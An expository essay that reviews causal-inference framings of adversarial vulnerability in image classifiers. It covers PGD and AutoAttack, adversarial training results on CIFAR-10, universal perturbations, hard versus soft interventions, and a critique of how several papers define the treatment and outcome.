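# Causal definitions of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers and the quantities they estimate

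## Background on adversarial perturbations and causal effects

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, too small for people to notice, that makes an image classifier err. Researchers have studied these perturbations in neural networks since about 2013, usually measuring a classifier's vulnerability by attacking it and counting the errors. Since about 2021, several groups have described this vulnerability using causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies how changing one quantity would affect another. In their description, the perturbation corresponds to a drug and the classifier's output to the patient's response. Whether this description provides information beyond the error count depends on details of both subjects.

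### The attack

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class probabilities. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The output is ten numbers that add up to one. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, interprets the k-th number as the probability that the image belongs to class k, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

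Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, called weights, to reduce a quantity called the loss on a large set of labelled images. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image instead, to drive the same loss up. Write $f$ for the classifier, $L$ for the loss, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker's problem is then

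$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the condition under the "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255: colour values run from 0 to 255, and none may move by more than 8. (The loss is a stand-in here. What the attacker really wants is for a wrong class to come out on top, but that is a yes-or-no matter and gives no hint of which way to move the pixels. The loss does.)

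No formula solves this problem, because the loss is a bumpy function of thousands of variables with many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for an approximate method called projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
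2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

One round of the search is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back within the perturbation budget. The method is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, so it aims to increase the loss itself. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 during training, and 20 steps of the same size in their hardest test.

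Robey points out that the search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The evidence that it does is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based searches would probably do no better, but allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

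Projected gradient descent (PGD) proved less reliable on other researchers' networks than expected. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that researchers had often mistaken a failed attack for a robust classifier, since both produce the same measured accuracy. It traced the failures partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the computed gradient of this loss rounds to exactly zero and the search stops. Dividing one such network's logits by a constant, which does not change its predictions, was enough to restart the search.

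AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published classifiers, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defended network labelled 89.48% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but none under the full ensemble. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the evaluation that researchers widely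 consider most reliable.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A stronger attack within the same budget can only lower robust accuracy, so any published figure is an upper bound on the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

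For ordinary classifiers, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about as wide as it can be. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 94.42% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as one minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

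$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, so the perturbations change as the network does. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

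Later defences improved on both figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for the 8/255 budget, all from 2018 to 2024. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

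The ceiling for robust accuracy is probably below 100%, because perturbations within a budget of 8/255 are sometimes visible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested three people and GPT-4 on the 2,629 test images that its best network misclassified under AutoAttack. All four did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. The paper estimates the ceiling at about 90%.

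### Causal effects, with a drug as the example

Lee, Kim and Ro (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, introduce causal inference with the question of what a drug does to blood pressure. The drug is the treatment and blood pressure is the outcome. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$, the blood pressure with the drug, and $Y(0)$, the blood pressure without it. The difference, $Y(1) - Y(0)$, is the drug's effect on that patient, and the mean difference over a population is the average treatment effect.

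Researchers can observe only one of a patient's two potential outcomes. If a patient takes the pill on Monday, nobody can see how that Monday would have gone without it. Withholding the pill the following month doesn't show this either, because by then the patient is older, may have changed diet, and may still feel the effects of the earlier doses. Medical researchers therefore compare groups of different people, which can lead to errors.

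In a hypothetical example, a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by exactly 10 points, and doctors give it mostly to older patients, whose blood pressure is already higher.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 80 people, mean 150 | 20 people, mean 160 |
| Younger patients | 20 people, mean 120 | 80 people, mean 130 |
| Everyone | 100 people, mean 144 | 100 people, mean 136 |

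In the bottom row, people on the drug have blood pressure 8 points higher than people off it because of age, not because the drug does harm. Age affects both who takes the drug and what their blood pressure is. A common cause of treatment and outcome is called a confounder.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the drug (the treatment, $X$) has an arrow to blood pressure (the outcome, $Y$), and age (the confounder, $C$) has arrows to both. Because of the path $X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, treatment and outcome can be correlated even if the drug does nothing.

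The do-operator distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of blood pressure among patients who happen to take dose $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution that would result if someone gave dose $x$ to everybody, which in the graph means deleting every arrow into $X$. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

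A randomised trial deletes the arrows physically, because a coin toss decides who takes the drug and age no longer has a say. Without a trial, but with the confounder on record, researchers can adjust for it by a formula that Tang and colleagues also set out:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c).$$

The formula takes the difference within each age group, then averages these differences, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In the table, the difference is −10 for both older and younger patients, so the adjusted answer is also −10, which is correct. Harder cases need other methods, such as instrumental variables when confounders were not recorded, and double machine learning when there are too many recorded confounders to tabulate.

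The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to measure, here the mean blood pressure if all 200 patients took the drug minus the mean if none did. An estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data, such as the adjustment formula, and the estimate is the number that procedure produces. The figure of +8 was calculated correctly and is a good estimate of how people who take the drug differ from people who don't, but it does not estimate the drug's effect, and collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this.

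*CauSec* (2026), a causal study of what drives the performance of tools that look for security flaws in software, checks for such mismatches by replacing the real treatment with an unrelated placebo variable and repeating the estimation. The estimated effect should then fall close to zero. If it does not, the estimator was picking up something other than the treatment.

### Vulnerability as an effect

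The causal papers all propose treating vulnerability as the effect of the perturbation on the classifier's output. Lee and colleagues describe perturbations as treatments and network predictions as outcomes.

The analogy with medicine fails in an important respect. A classifier with fixed weights stays the same between runs, so anyone who has it can run it on both the original and the perturbed image and observe both potential outcomes. Much of the method described above exists because one of those outcomes is usually missing. A causal measure of vulnerability therefore needs some other justification for its complexity, and whether it has one depends on two choices that the shared proposal leaves open.

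One choice in defining the effect is what to change. The change could be one fixed pattern of pixels added to every image, like a drug dose that is the same for every patient. But PGD computes a new perturbation for each image from its pixels, its label and the model's weights, which is more like a doctor's policy for prescribing. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) allows for both by making the perturbation a variable in a causal graph. Setting it to zero (a hard intervention) yields ordinary images, and changing the rule that generates it (a soft intervention) yields attacked ones. The change could also be in what the picture shows. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) defines a model's "natural vulnerability" as the average effect on its errors of switching some irrelevant attribute of the input while the true class stays the same.

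The other choice is which output to measure. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) considered two options in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, a study of how easily text classifiers learn to recognise typing errors and similar noise. If the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the average treatment effect is the accuracy on perturbed examples minus the accuracy on unperturbed ones. If the outcome is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the same perturbation can have a different effect. For example, if an attack lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the prediction, the effect is −0.40 on the probability but zero on correctness.

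## The treatment: a fixed perturbation, an attack procedure or a change in the scene

Researchers who call the perturbation a treatment have used the term for at least four things: one pattern of pixel changes added to every image, a procedure that computes a new pattern for each image, a random pattern, and a change to the scene the image shows. These can have very different effects on the same classifier.

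### One perturbation for every image

The simplest treatment is $do(E = v)$, which sets the perturbation $E$ to $v$ and so adds the same pattern to every image. This is a hard intervention, which *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) defines in the usual way as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant.

It isn't obvious that a small fixed pattern could do much harm, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that it can. They looked for a single $v$, changing no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, that would alter a network's prediction on most images. Their program goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change the prediction on an image, the program finds the smallest extra push that would do so, adds it to $v$, and pulls $v$ back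 within the budget. They used 10,000 training images and tested the results on 50,000 new photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Depending on the network, $v$ changed the prediction on 77.8% to 93.7% of them. (The six networks were current in 2016 and are now history.)

The perturbation $v$ is not unique. Shuffling the training images gave patterns that were nearly orthogonal to one another, so "the effect of a universal perturbation" is always the effect of some particular $v$. Most of the perturbed images also ended up in a few "dominant" classes. A fixed perturbation pushes images in the same direction whatever they show, so an image that already belongs to a dominant class may still be classified correctly.

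Whether an intervention counts as hard also depends on the variable. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) uses adding a constant to a variable as a simple example of a *soft* intervention, because the variable still depends on its usual causes. A universal perturbation adds the same values to the pixels of every photograph, so it is a soft intervention on the pixels even though it is a hard intervention on $E$. A hard intervention on the pixels would replace every photograph with the same one.

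### An attack as a rule

Projected gradient descent is not a value of $E$ but a rule for producing one. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang and colleagues put that rule into a causal graph. The natural image $X$ has two groups of causes, its content, which also determines the label $Y$, and its style, which does not. The perturbed image is made from $X$ and $E$, and the perturbation has its own equation:

$$E := \mathcal{M}(X, Y, \theta, U_E).$$

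Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights and $U_E$ is anything else that affects $E$, such as the attack's random starting point. The hard intervention $do(E = 0)$, which gives natural images, replaces this equation with a constant. An attack is a soft intervention that keeps the arrows into $E$ but replaces the function $\mathcal{M}$ with one that searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. *CausalAdv* cites Eberhardt and Scheines's *Interventions and Causal Inference*, among other works, for the distinction between hard and soft interventions.

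*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that hard interventions are a special case of soft ones, since a rule may ignore its inputs and always return the same value. The most harmful rule within a budget therefore does at least as much damage as the most harmful constant within the same budget.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that deleting arguments of $\mathcal{M}$ gives other kinds of attack. Deleting $\theta$ gives black-box attacks, which use only the image and its label, and deleting $X$ gives universal attacks. This is a useful way to sort attacks, but both statements need some qualification.

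- Without $X$, the rule can still read the label. $\mathcal{M}(Y, \theta, U_E)$ produces one perturbation per class, which is not universal. To get a single pattern for all images, $Y$ has to go as well.
- Many black-box attacks do depend on $\theta$. AutoAttack's random search, for example, runs the classifier on candidate images and keeps the changes that help, so the weights influence $E$ through the outputs. The arrow disappears only if the attacker never consults the target, for example by reusing a perturbation computed for another network. Even that can work: the universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network, VGG-19, changed more than 53% of predictions on each of the other five.

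An attack program normally takes the classifier's parameters $\theta$ as an argument, so running the same program on two classifiers produces different perturbations, which complicates any comparison of defences.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the graph for explanation, producing visible, meaningful edits that show what would change a classifier's prediction. Its diagram looks almost the same, but the treatment has little in common with the original. The arrow into the perturbation comes from the *predicted* label instead of the true one, and the rule moves the image towards a chosen class instead of away from the correct one.

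### A perturbation drawn at random

The experimenter can also draw $E$ from a probability distribution. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) calls this a stochastic policy and treats it as a mixture of hard interventions $do(E = e)$, each with a stated probability that may depend on other variables.

Papers differ on whether drawing noise independently of the image is a hard or soft intervention. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) counts giving a variable any new distribution as a soft intervention. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design* defines a hard intervention as one that makes a variable independent of its causes, which would make this noise a hard intervention. The important distinction for vulnerability is whether the draw depends on the image.

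A perturbation chosen without using the classifier usually does much less harm than an attack of the same size. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has magnitude $w$. An attacker who moves each number by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $3072\,\epsilon w$. If the direction of each move is random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon w$, or about $55\,\epsilon w$, which is smaller by a factor of about 55.

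Real experiments mix these treatments. To make the VGG-F network more robust, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained it further, adding to a random half of the images a pattern drawn at random from a pool of ten universal perturbations. Afterwards, a newly computed universal perturbation changed 76.2% of predictions, down from 93.7%. According to a footnote, only the direction of each pattern was fixed, and its size was set for each image to the smallest that fooled the classifier. The treatment used in training was therefore partly a fixed perturbation and partly an attack procedure.

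### A worked example with two images

Suppose there are only two equally common images, each a single number $x$. The image with label $y = +1$ has $x = 0.5$ and the image with label $y = -1$ has $x = -0.5$. The classifier gives the correct class the probability $\sigma(10yx)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. For both images $10yx = 5$, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.993. The budget is 0.6, slightly more than the distance from either image to the decision boundary at zero.

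| Treatment | Mean probability of the correct class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.993 | 100% |
| Add 0.6 to both images | 0.634 | 50% |
| Add −0.6y, a shift that depends on the image | 0.269 | 0% |
| Add a random number, uniform between −0.6 and 0.6 | 0.891 | 92% |

Adding 0.6 to both images moves the positive one from 0.5 to 1.1, further from the boundary, and the probability of its correct label rises to almost exactly 1. The negative image moves from −0.5 to 0.1, across the boundary, and the probability of its correct label falls to $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$. The mean of the two probabilities is 0.634. The shift of $-0.6y$ moves both images across the boundary, so both probabilities fall to 0.269 and the classifier gets both images wrong.

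Another candidate is the average derivative, the rate at which the mean probability changes as a fixed shift grows from zero. A tiny shift to the right raises the positive image's probability by about 0.066 per unit and lowers the negative image's at the same rate, so the average is exactly 0.

The effect of the perturbation on the mean probability is therefore −0.359 for the fixed shift, −0.724 for the per-image shift and −0.103 for the random one, while the average derivative is 0. These are different estimands, so a researcher who estimated the derivative perfectly and concluded that the classifier was safe would still be wrong about the attack.

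One might hope to recover the attack's effect from the effects of fixed shifts, by measuring the mean outcome under every possible $do(E = e)$. That does not work either. A shift of +0.6 gives a mean of 0.634, and so does a shift of −0.6, and no weighted average of 0.634 and 0.634 is 0.269. What does work is the approach in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which obtains the effect of a policy from the effects of fixed values *within* groups that share whatever the policy responds to. If the rule is $E = g(Z)$, then

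$$P(\text{outcome} \mid do(E = g(Z))) = \sum_z P(\text{outcome} \mid do(E = g(z)), z)\,P(z).$$

In the example, $Z$ is the label. The probability is 0.269 for both the positive image under −0.6 and the negative image under +0.6, and their average is the correct answer. For real photographs, the attack depends on every pixel, so each group contains a single image and applying the formula amounts to running the attack.

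The example also shows how an attack's records can give a misleading estimate of a perturbation's effect. The images that receive +0.6 in the per-image attack are all negative, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Accuracy *given* $E = 0.6$ is therefore 0%, while accuracy under $do(E = 0.6)$ is 50%, because the label influences both the perturbation and the outcome, just as age influenced both the prescription and the blood pressure in the drug example.

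### Changes in the scene

All the treatments so far act on pixels. Some researchers instead apply the treatment to the causes of the image. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) divides those causes into the label, hidden causes that cannot be manipulated in the given setting (such as a person's handwriting style), and causes that can (such as the position or rotation of a written digit). It defines a valid perturbation as an intervention on the manipulable causes that leaves the label and the non-manipulable causes unchanged. Setting the manipulation to zero gives clean data, much as $do(E=0)$ does in *CausalAdv*.

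Under this definition, ordinary adversarial attacks are one special kind of manipulation. The definition also covers changes that no pixel budget would allow, such as sliding a digit sideways, which alters many pixels by the full range from black to white. The choice of manipulation also matters. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, training a network on digits shifted in one direction made it worse at recognising digits shifted in the other, so robustness to "shifts" in general would be too vague an estimand.

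Changing a cause also changes the variables that depend on it, whereas changing only a measurement does not. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank's credit model. An attacker who alters an applicant's income but not the debt-to-income ratio describes an applicant who cannot exist. The paper's method, CADE, therefore recovers the unobserved details specific to the example (abduction), changes the chosen variable (action), and recomputes everything that depends on that variable (prediction).

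Their linear example shows how much the last step matters. The target $y$ depends on $x_1$, and $x_2$ depends on both $y$ and $x_3$. If every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the best linear prediction of $y$ is

$$\hat{y} = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3.$$

If $x_3$ rises by 1 and its effects follow, $x_2$ also rises by 1, the two changes cancel, and the prediction does not change. If $x_3$ rises by 1 while $x_2$ is held fixed, as in an attack on raw inputs, the prediction falls by 0.5. The effect of "a change of 1 in $x_3$" therefore depends on whether $x_2$ is allowed to respond. Raising $x_2$ directly changes the prediction but not $y$, because $x_2$ is an effect of $y$ and the predictor has learned to infer $y$ from it.

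For images, Cai and colleagues use a generative model that encodes a picture as a few hidden variables and decodes them back into a picture. One test uses synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the shadow that the light casts, and the classifier predicts the pendulum's angle. Attacks with access to the classifier's gradients succeeded on 98.6% of pictures when they changed the shadow's length and on 95.0% when they changed its position. Moving the light and letting the shadow follow succeeded on 75.3%, although by the same reasoning as for $x_3$ it should have had little effect. The proposed explanation is that the classifiers had overfitted to perfectly drawn pictures and made errors on the slightly imperfect ones from the generative model. If that is right, part of the treatment was redrawing the picture. A fairer baseline, again like a placebo, would be the same picture put through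 the generative model with nothing changed.

In their results on photographs of faces, where the classifier judges whether a person is young, adversarial training reduced the effect of pixel changes but not of scene changes, which gives some reason to treat the two separately. Random changes to the hidden variables, made without using any classifier, succeeded about equally often against an ordinary network (25.9%) and an adversarially trained one (25.8%). Pixel perturbations computed with PGD on the ordinary network succeeded 100% of the time against that network and 0.5% of the time against the adversarially trained one, though a new attack computed on the second network would have succeeded more often.

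A pixel perturbation needs no causal graph, but a scene intervention is only as well defined as the graph that describes the scene. Cai and colleagues suspect that the graph they used for faces is incomplete, and they describe obtaining such graphs as an open problem.

### Whether "perturbed within the budget" is one treatment

A yes-or-no treatment, with an image either unperturbed or perturbed within the budget, groups many different perturbations together. Epidemiologists know this problem as multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery by different surgeons. If the surgeon affects the result, a patient has no single outcome "with surgery", so the outcome must be written as $Y(a, k)$, for treatment $a$ in version $k$. The $k$ can be dropped only if every version would give the same outcome, a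 condition they call treatment variation irrelevance.

Perturbations within a budget badly fail this condition. In the two-image example, versions within the budget of 0.6 can move each image's probability anywhere from 0.269 to almost 1. Some of them help the classifier, so the effect of "being perturbed" could even be slightly positive. Changing nothing is also within the budget, so some "treated" images could be identical to untreated ones.

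But the failure is a matter of degree. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* stresses that people can get different versions of an exposure, as long as the differences don't meaningfully change its effect. Two runs of PGD from different random starting points are different versions, but the starting point hardly mattered on the networks of Mądry and colleagues. The choice between PGD and AutoAttack can matter a great deal, because a network may withstand PGD and fail completely under AutoAttack.

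Where versions do matter, one can still define an overall effect by giving each individual the version they would in fact have received. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that any claim that a treatment beats the control then holds only relative to the current way of assigning versions. Medicine has a current way because hospitals already have surgeons on staff. Perturbations have no existing assignment to photographs, so the researcher chooses the rule, which becomes part of the treatment. "A perturbation of at most 8/255" therefore describes a set of treatments, and to specify a single one the researcher has to state the rule, as in "PGD with 20 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, run against this network".

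The same paper shows that the rule can matter even when the yes-or-no label stays the same. Suppose the treatment is "exercise for at least 30 minutes a day". One rule sets everybody who does less to exactly 30 minutes. Another gives each of them a random amount, drawn from the exercise times of similar people who already do at least 30 minutes. Both rules make the label true of everyone, but they may prevent different numbers of heart attacks.

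Some epidemiologists reject the demand for precision. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, treats consistency, the condition that links the observed outcome to a well-defined potential outcome, as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, on this view, obesity could never count as a cause of death, because exercise and liposuction may both lower weight but with different results, and that epidemiologists would end up studying only interventions. The objection is somewhat persuasive for scene changes, since knowing that a classifier depends on the background can be informative even without a list of every way to alter it. It is much weaker for pixel changes, because an attack is a computer program and specifying it exactly takes no extra work.

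Statisticians call treatments of this kind modified treatment policies. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2020) defines such a policy as a function that takes the treatment a person would naturally have received, together with that person's history, and returns a new value. In the paper's application, the policy raises a measure of blood oxygen by 50 units in patients with respiratory failure. Díaz and colleagues prefer these policies partly because people can exercise a bit more than they do now, but nobody could make everyone exercise for exactly 30 minutes.

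An attack fits this definition if the treatment variable is the image itself. The natural value is the original photograph, the policy returns $x + \delta(x, y)$, and the budget limits how far the new value may lie from the natural one. A universal perturbation is then an additive shift, the textbook case. If the treatment variable is the perturbation $E$, the definition adds nothing, because the natural perturbation of every image is zero. *Longitudinal Generalizations of the Average Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2024) would then class the attack as a dynamic treatment rule, which depends on a unit's other characteristics but not on its natural treatment.

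The statistical theory of these policies applies less well to adversarial attacks than their definition does. To estimate a policy's effect from existing records, Díaz and colleagues assume positivity, meaning that any value the policy assigns to a person also occurs naturally among people with the same history. A collection of ordinary photographs contains practically no images with a perturbation optimised against a particular network, so estimating the attack's effect requires making the perturbed images and running the classifier on them.

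## The outcome: the true label or the classifier's prediction

If an attack makes a classifier predict "ship" for a photograph of an airplane, the label (what the picture shows) stays the same and the prediction (the classifier's output) changes. In the causal papers, $Y$ usually denotes the outcome, but it means the label in some, the prediction in others, and in some a single argument requires it to be both. This choice determines whether the image and the outcome can have a confounder. Below, $Y$ is the label and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction.

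### Why a fixed classifier has no confounder

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) drew the distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* while working on a different problem, how to divide credit for a program's output among its inputs. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers that go into the program. In the world, the thing to be predicted may cause the features, as a disease causes the symptoms entered into a diagnostic program, but inside the computer the inputs cause the output. A footnote specifies that the outcome they study is the system's output, not a property of the external world.

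For an image classifier with fixed weights, the pixels are the complete list of inputs, so

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(X=x)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid X=x).$$

When the prediction is simply the highest-scoring class, both sides are 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The program does the same arithmetic on image $x$ whether somebody found the image in a collection or typed in its pixels by hand. A confounder would need some route to the prediction that bypasses the pixels, and there isn't one. (Some classifiers add random noise of their own. The identity still holds, as long as the noise is independent of the image.)

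The identity requires setting the whole image. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal in the data, and a program that returns the first and ignores the second. When the second input is observed to be 1, the output is always 1. If someone sets the second input to 1 and lets the first vary as usual, the average output is 1/2, the same as before. Observing the second input and setting it give different results because the two inputs are correlated in the data. The same could happen with part of an image, such as the grass behind a dog, so confounding is a concern when estimating the effect of backgrounds on predictions. It is not a concern for an attack, because an attack sets every pixel.

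When the outcome is the true label, observing the pixels and setting them give different probabilities. Replacing the pixels of a photograph does not change what stood in front of the camera, so $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ equals $P(Y)$, which is 10% for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But for a clear photograph of an airplane, $P(Y=\text{airplane} \mid X=x)$ is close to 1, a gap of about 0.9. As in the umbrella example, the pixels are good evidence of the label but do not cause it. The gap is this large even for an ordinary photograph that nobody has attacked, so it does not measure vulnerability.

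A third possible meaning of "the label" is the answer a person gives when looking at the picture. In that case the pixels do cause the label, and the person is in effect a second classifier.

### Tang and colleagues' definition

Tang and colleagues define vulnerability through this gap. In their causal graph, a hidden pattern $C$ points to both the image $X$ and the outcome, which they call the prediction, and $X$ also points to the outcome. Their example of a hidden pattern is the number of vertical edges in a picture of the digit 1. A network that counts edges will often be right without having learned the shape of the digit. Their argument has four steps, where $y'$ is the wrong class the attacker is aiming for.

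1. $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the total effect of the image and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is its causal effect. The difference is the confounding effect of $C$.
2. An attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises $P(Y=y' \mid X=x+\delta)$.
3. A valid perturbation leaves the meaning of the picture alone, so $P(Y=y' \mid do(X=x+\delta))$ is the same for every $\delta$ within the budget.
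4. Subtracting a constant does not move a maximum, so the attacker is also solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; P(Y=y' \mid X=x+\delta) - P(Y=y' \mid do(X=x+\delta)),$$

which is a confounding effect.

The algebra in step 4 is correct, but it would also work with any other quantity that doesn't depend on $\delta$. The conclusion therefore depends on the first three steps, and I think no single meaning of $Y$ makes all three true.

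If $Y$ is the prediction, step 2 is correct, but by the identity above the gap in step 1 is zero for every image, attacked or not. Step 3 is also false, because if an attack raises the network's probability for "ship" from 0.02 to 0.97, setting the pixels to $x+\delta$ raises it by the same amount. If $Y$ is the label, step 3 is true but step 2 is false, because the attack does not make the picture any more likely to show a ship.

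A mixed reading, in which the first term is the network's output and the second is a person's answer, does better. The gap is then 0.97 minus roughly 0, and it measures how far the network departs from human judgement, which is worth measuring. But it compares two functions of the same pixels, with no common cause involved, and because the second term is constant, the gap adds no information beyond the attacker's success rate.

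The most charitable interpretation concerns training. A network trained on labelled photographs learns roughly the $P(Y \mid X)$ of its training data. If a hidden pattern is correlated with the label in that data, the network may come to depend on the pattern, and an attacker can then alter it. The confounding is in the data, not in how the trained network's prediction depends on the pixels. This is a claim about what networks learn, so it has to be tested by experiment.

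Tang and colleagues offer one, on an artificial dataset. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a triangle, a square or a circle, plus coloured blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. In triangle images, each block is blue with probability 80%, green with 10% and red with 10%. The 80% colour is green in square images and red in circle images, and the other two colours again have 10% each. Every additional blue block multiplies the odds of a triangle against a square by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so a network can classify most images with several blocks from the colours alone. When Tang and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network with PGD, the perturbations mostly changed the colours and barely altered the shapes. When they attacked a network trained with CiiV, their defence, the perturbations altered the shapes.

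So an attack does exploit a strong colour shortcut if the training data contain one. The result doesn't show whether photographs contain such shortcuts. Tang and colleagues also set the attack budget at 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, so that every attack would succeed. Nor are the colours confounders in the sense of the causal graph. The program that makes the images sets the colours according to the shape, so colour here is an effect of the class and has no arrow to the label.

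### Style and label in *CausalAdv*

*CausalAdv*, by Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes the label, $Y$, from the network's prediction, $Q_\theta(Y \mid X)$. Its graph also links the label to the irrelevant factors differently. Content alone determines the label, and style is independent of content, so style and label are independent until the image is known.

The image is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on a common effect can make its causes dependent. Suppose half of all animals are black and half white, half of all photographs are taken in good light and half in dim light, and colour and lighting are independent. A photograph comes out dark if the animal is black or the light is dim. Among dark photographs, colour and lighting are dependent, because the animal must be black if the light was good but has only a one-half chance of being black if the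 light was dim.

From this association Zhang and colleagues derive the origin of adversarial vulnerability. They assume that attacks work through factors irrelevant to the task, because a change in the relevant ones would alter people's answers too. They then split the relation between label and image by style:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s).$$

They argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so attacked images must differ from natural ones in the last factor, the association between label and style given the image. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they focus too much on this spurious correlation.

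The graph doesn't establish that, because it has no node for the prediction and so cannot show what a network relies on. The association also arises only when the image leaves both style and label in doubt. The example above recorded only whether the photograph was dark, but a full colour photograph would usually show the animal's colour. If the image determines the label, then $P(Y \mid X, s)$ equals $P(Y \mid X)$ and knowing the style adds nothing. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are clear enough for a person to label, so there may be little association of this kind to exploit.

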